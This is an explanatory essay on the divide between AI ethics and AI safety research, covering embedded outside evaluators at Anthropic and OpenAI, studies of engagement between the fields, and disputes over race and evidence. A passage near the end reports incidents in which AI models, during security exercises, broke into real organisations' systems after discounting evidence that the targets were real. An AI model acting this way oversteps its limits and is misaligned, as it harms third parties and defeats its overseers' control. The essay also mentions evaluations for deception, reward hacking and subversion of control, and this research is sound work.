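In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to six people from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce published details of its work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

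| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Access | Internal tools, office space and company equipment | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits |
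| Publication | Own reports, with redactions that Anthropic can require | Own report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models | Public reports that may explain the limits on the work |

The companies have more control than the auditors over what an audit covers. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Anthropic chose METR, and had declined a month earlier to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, so it avoids one of the pressures the Gujarat auditors faced. But it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027 and the two haven't finalised the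 arrangements.

The assessors have much more access than Casper and colleagues' black-box auditor would, but less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

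METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much an assessor can publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

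Readers can therefore learn what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasons. This matters more than it would in an ordinary financial audit, where an accountant applies known rules to private books and the public can trust the result without seeing the books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Other researchers need the evidence to develop better methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

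Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report on 27 November. Anthropic's Pip White refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a reply with the same title (2026), Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that Anthropic could keep the material from competitors without keeping it from Parliament.

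The weakest part of these arrangements is the follow-up to a bad finding. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there, but its published terms don't oblige OpenAI to fix anything or delay a release. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

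The work that Transluce and Apollo Research have described doesn't cover discrimination, and neither do most companies' safety frameworks. METR's list of current projects includes autonomous capabilities, AI that improves itself, monitoring systems and incident investigations, but not discrimination. On outside access, the agreement that Stix and Maas hoped for has run into the difficulty they foresaw. Both fields wanted outsiders inside AI companies, but the first outsiders have gone in to answer alignment researchers' questions.

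There is a case for starting there, because anyone can test a released model for hiring bias by changing the names on a set of CVs, but only an insider can examine an unreleased one. Still, adding fairness to the assessors' work might take little extra effort. Transluce's staff will read models' raw reasoning to look for deception, and could also check whether a model ranking job applicants considers their ethnicity without mentioning it in its answer. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about adding it to Anthropic's evaluators, and Solaiman has long worked on measuring the social impact of AI. If the talks succeed, Anthropic could ask for this kind of test.

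## What keeps the fields apart, and should the gap be closed?

Researchers can share problems and methods and still ignore each other in their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers to see how often that happens. Half came from FAccT and AIES, and the rest were safety papers from peer-reviewed venues and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

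Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort the papers into four modes of engagement. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other field, and disengagement means leaving it alone. Compartmentalized coexistence means presenting both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. Critical bridging, the mode they favour, means working on shared problems while stating disagreements openly. For example, researchers from both fields might design an evaluation together.

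A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discusses the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Disengaged papers, which scored 1 or 2 on both scales, made up 95.4% of the total. The other 163 papers scored above 2 on at least one scale.

| Mode | Discusses the other field's positions | Combines both fields' ideas | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
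|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Little | A lot | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Bridging | A lot | A lot | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Confrontation | A lot | Little | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to coexist with the other field, and nearly twice as likely to bridge the two.

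Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but some of the 95.4% of papers scored as disengaged probably reflect ordinary specialisation, as with co-authorship. The scoring may also undercount cooperation, because a paper that builds a joint method without mentioning the dispute between the fields counts as coexistence rather than bridging. But even counted together, coexistence and bridging account for less than 4% of papers.

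The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the rarer modes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their scores agreed with the model's at 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on integration, which is moderate at best. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but those figures aren't an independent check. Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. If the model misplaced 2% of the whole disengaged group, it missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found.

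Work that engages both fields is most often about values. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model to predict people's preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers also discuss values, often arguing that contested values cannot be combined into a single target.

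None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness to attacks, although 20% of disengaged papers do. This omission matters because technical safeguards can have unfair side effects. Some methods for reducing toxic language, for instance, have made models biased against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

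### Ideology and culture

People often enter the two fields by different routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models while following safety research on the forums. Such a student could become an expert without reading a FAccT paper. But Ahmed and colleagues don't study the ethics community in the same depth, so they can't show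 that its culture is more open.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its moral roots in twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping beliefs and movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres think that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build such AI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. For a researcher who accepts this, working with the safety community could mean lending respectability to people who cause harm.

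Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a creed. The TESCREAL label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would lead to deaths. According to Brennan, the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which is much the same policy Yudkowsky wants.

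The history of an idea matters for trust and for understanding why funders chose to fund research on some questions rather than others. It can't show whether a particular model deceives its users, because a sound test for deception should give the same result whatever the tester believes about future generations.

### Does catastrophe distract from present harm?

A common complaint about safety research is that talk of extinction takes attention, talent and money away from people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk diverts public attention. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group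 read none.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

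These experiments measure public opinion, so they don't test the charge about funding. Funding may involve a trade-off even though people can worry about two things at once, because a foundation can't spend the same money twice. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of IASEAI that "the safety groups have money and presence". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some alignment researchers dispute that there is an imbalance. Grant records from before and after funders took up catastrophic risk would be better evidence than either side's impressions.

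Bristow and colleagues also point out that talk of existential risk can serve AI companies by making their products seem powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. Some ethics researchers want alignment researchers to acknowledge this, whether or not the risk is real. Alignment researchers would concede little by doing so, because a warning can be true even if it is useful to a company.

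### Complaints from the safety side

Bristow and colleagues also collected the safety side's complaints. Alignment researchers say that ethics researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. They compare working only on current harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also object to insults such as "pseudo-religious" and to colleagues being punished socially or professionally for raising concerns in good faith. Bristow and colleagues present both sides as stereotypes and withhold some of their sources to protect individuals, so readers can't trace every complaint.

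More civility would help, but it wouldn't resolve the underlying disagreement. Bristow and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from differing views on how likely it is that AI will become impossible to control. They suggest that opponents work together to find testable claims, and that researchers say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.

Another complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is practical. Ethics research often criticises whole institutions, and engineers can find it hard to turn that criticism into changes to a system. This is sometimes true, but model cards came from ethics research and gave engineers something specific to do.

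Other safety researchers may worry that a broad definition of safety, like the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, would dilute work on catastrophe. If biased output and loss of control both count as safety problems, a company could work on whichever is cheaper and claim to have made its products safer. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, shows how much can depend on the definition. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety matter, while a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, concentrated on mass casualties and major financial damage, so a model could satisfy only one of them.

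Wang argues that a loosely defined word lets groups with different aims cooperate, but Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements also applies. If a law or company policy sets separate requirements for discrimination and loss of control, no one can use progress on one to excuse neglecting the other.

### Whose harms count as safety?

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the prevailing idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats white, prosperous people as if they stood for all humanity. On this view, a harm that would reach those people counts as a catastrophe, while a harm that falls on Black people counts as bias.

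To test the argument, they had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics, which had 6.0%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 mentioned harm to people or social groups, 8 mentioned race, and none mentioned Black communities.

The definitions produce part of this result because each paper could belong to only one class. Safety covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control, while ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A study of social bias in a language model therefore normally counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro accept that the separation is "partly true by construction" and offer three checks that they say don't depend on the labels.

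The study's first check, how often safety papers mention race, depends on the labels, because most papers about race had already been labeled as ethics. The second check is better. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. The most convincing check is where those 254 papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55% of them, despite accounting for only 2.5% of all the papers in the study, while four machine-learning conferences that accounted for 76% published 12%.

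The data also bear on the complaints about distraction and dilution. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of the total stayed fairly steady, though it fell at the machine-learning and language conferences. Safety research therefore didn't shrink ethics research, but ethics research might have grown faster without it. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where more of that work appears, but a narrow definition of safety evidently doesn't guarantee much peer-reviewed research on catastrophe.

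Company policies show a similar division. Leading developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most set no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale." Its framework shows that one document can cover both discrimination and catastrophic risks, although a company could still argue that discrimination law already covers the problem and that thresholds are meant for irreversible disasters.

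Safety measures can cause racial harm. Silva and Oduro found studies in which detoxification, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented all of this work as ethics, although it describes faults in safety measures.

### What still counts as hypothetical?

The fields also disagree about evidence. FAccT excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns". *Big bang, low bar* notes that the *Washington Post* has called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk", and discusses a *Nature* editorial that contrasted such fears with "actual risks".

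Some of what alignment researchers feared has now happened. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed part of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

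A study of these incidents could easily meet FAccT's requirements. It would have to explain the model's reasoning, but also the configuration error, why Anthropic's tests gave no warning, and the effects on the organisations attacked. FAccT's rule would still exclude a paper about an imagined future system with no connection to existing systems or the people around them.

The incidents don't show that such a future system is likely. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight, and no goals beyond the assigned task. A takeover would require much more than recklessness. But it makes little sense to require a documented case of a disaster that could happen only once, so researchers have to judge indirect evidence, such as whether reckless behaviour becomes more or less common as models improve. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, two newer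 models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved.

The fields also differ in their methods. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers used automated measurements. Only 1% of safety papers studied people directly, compared with 11% of ethics papers. Yet researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what their designers claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore think the largest opportunity to bridge the fields is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

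### The case for staying separate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging the fields only on research problems. They say merging the two communities, or reconciling their worldviews, may be neither feasible nor desirable, because a forced synthesis would dilute the independent lines of inquiry that separate groups can pursue. If all researchers learned the same methods and applied to the same funders, they would probably overlook the same problems.

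Critics also need somewhere to publish. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) write in *'Taking Stock at FAccT'* that the conference helps foster a niche where critical scholars can voice their concerns freely. They ran a session and an online poll in which participants proposed and voted on statements about the conference, then wrote a report for its leaders. Critics might find it harder to publish attacks on AI companies or safety funders at a joint conference that depended on them. FAccT already has some ties to industry, since one of its programme chairs in both 2026 and 2027 came from Google Research.

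A merger could also happen on the richer field's terms. One expert quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* said attempts at bridging at IASEAI "didn't quite work this year", and the study warns that unification from above could lead to academic gatekeeping. Silva and Oduro worry that others will use their findings to absorb research on race into AI safety "on safety's existing terms". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative, and that bridging might sometimes weaken AI governance.

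These are good reasons not to merge the fields, but critical bridging doesn't require a merger. Independent research can correct another field's mistakes only if people in that field read it. For example, the research on African American English can't improve a hate-speech filter unless the engineer building the filter knows about it.
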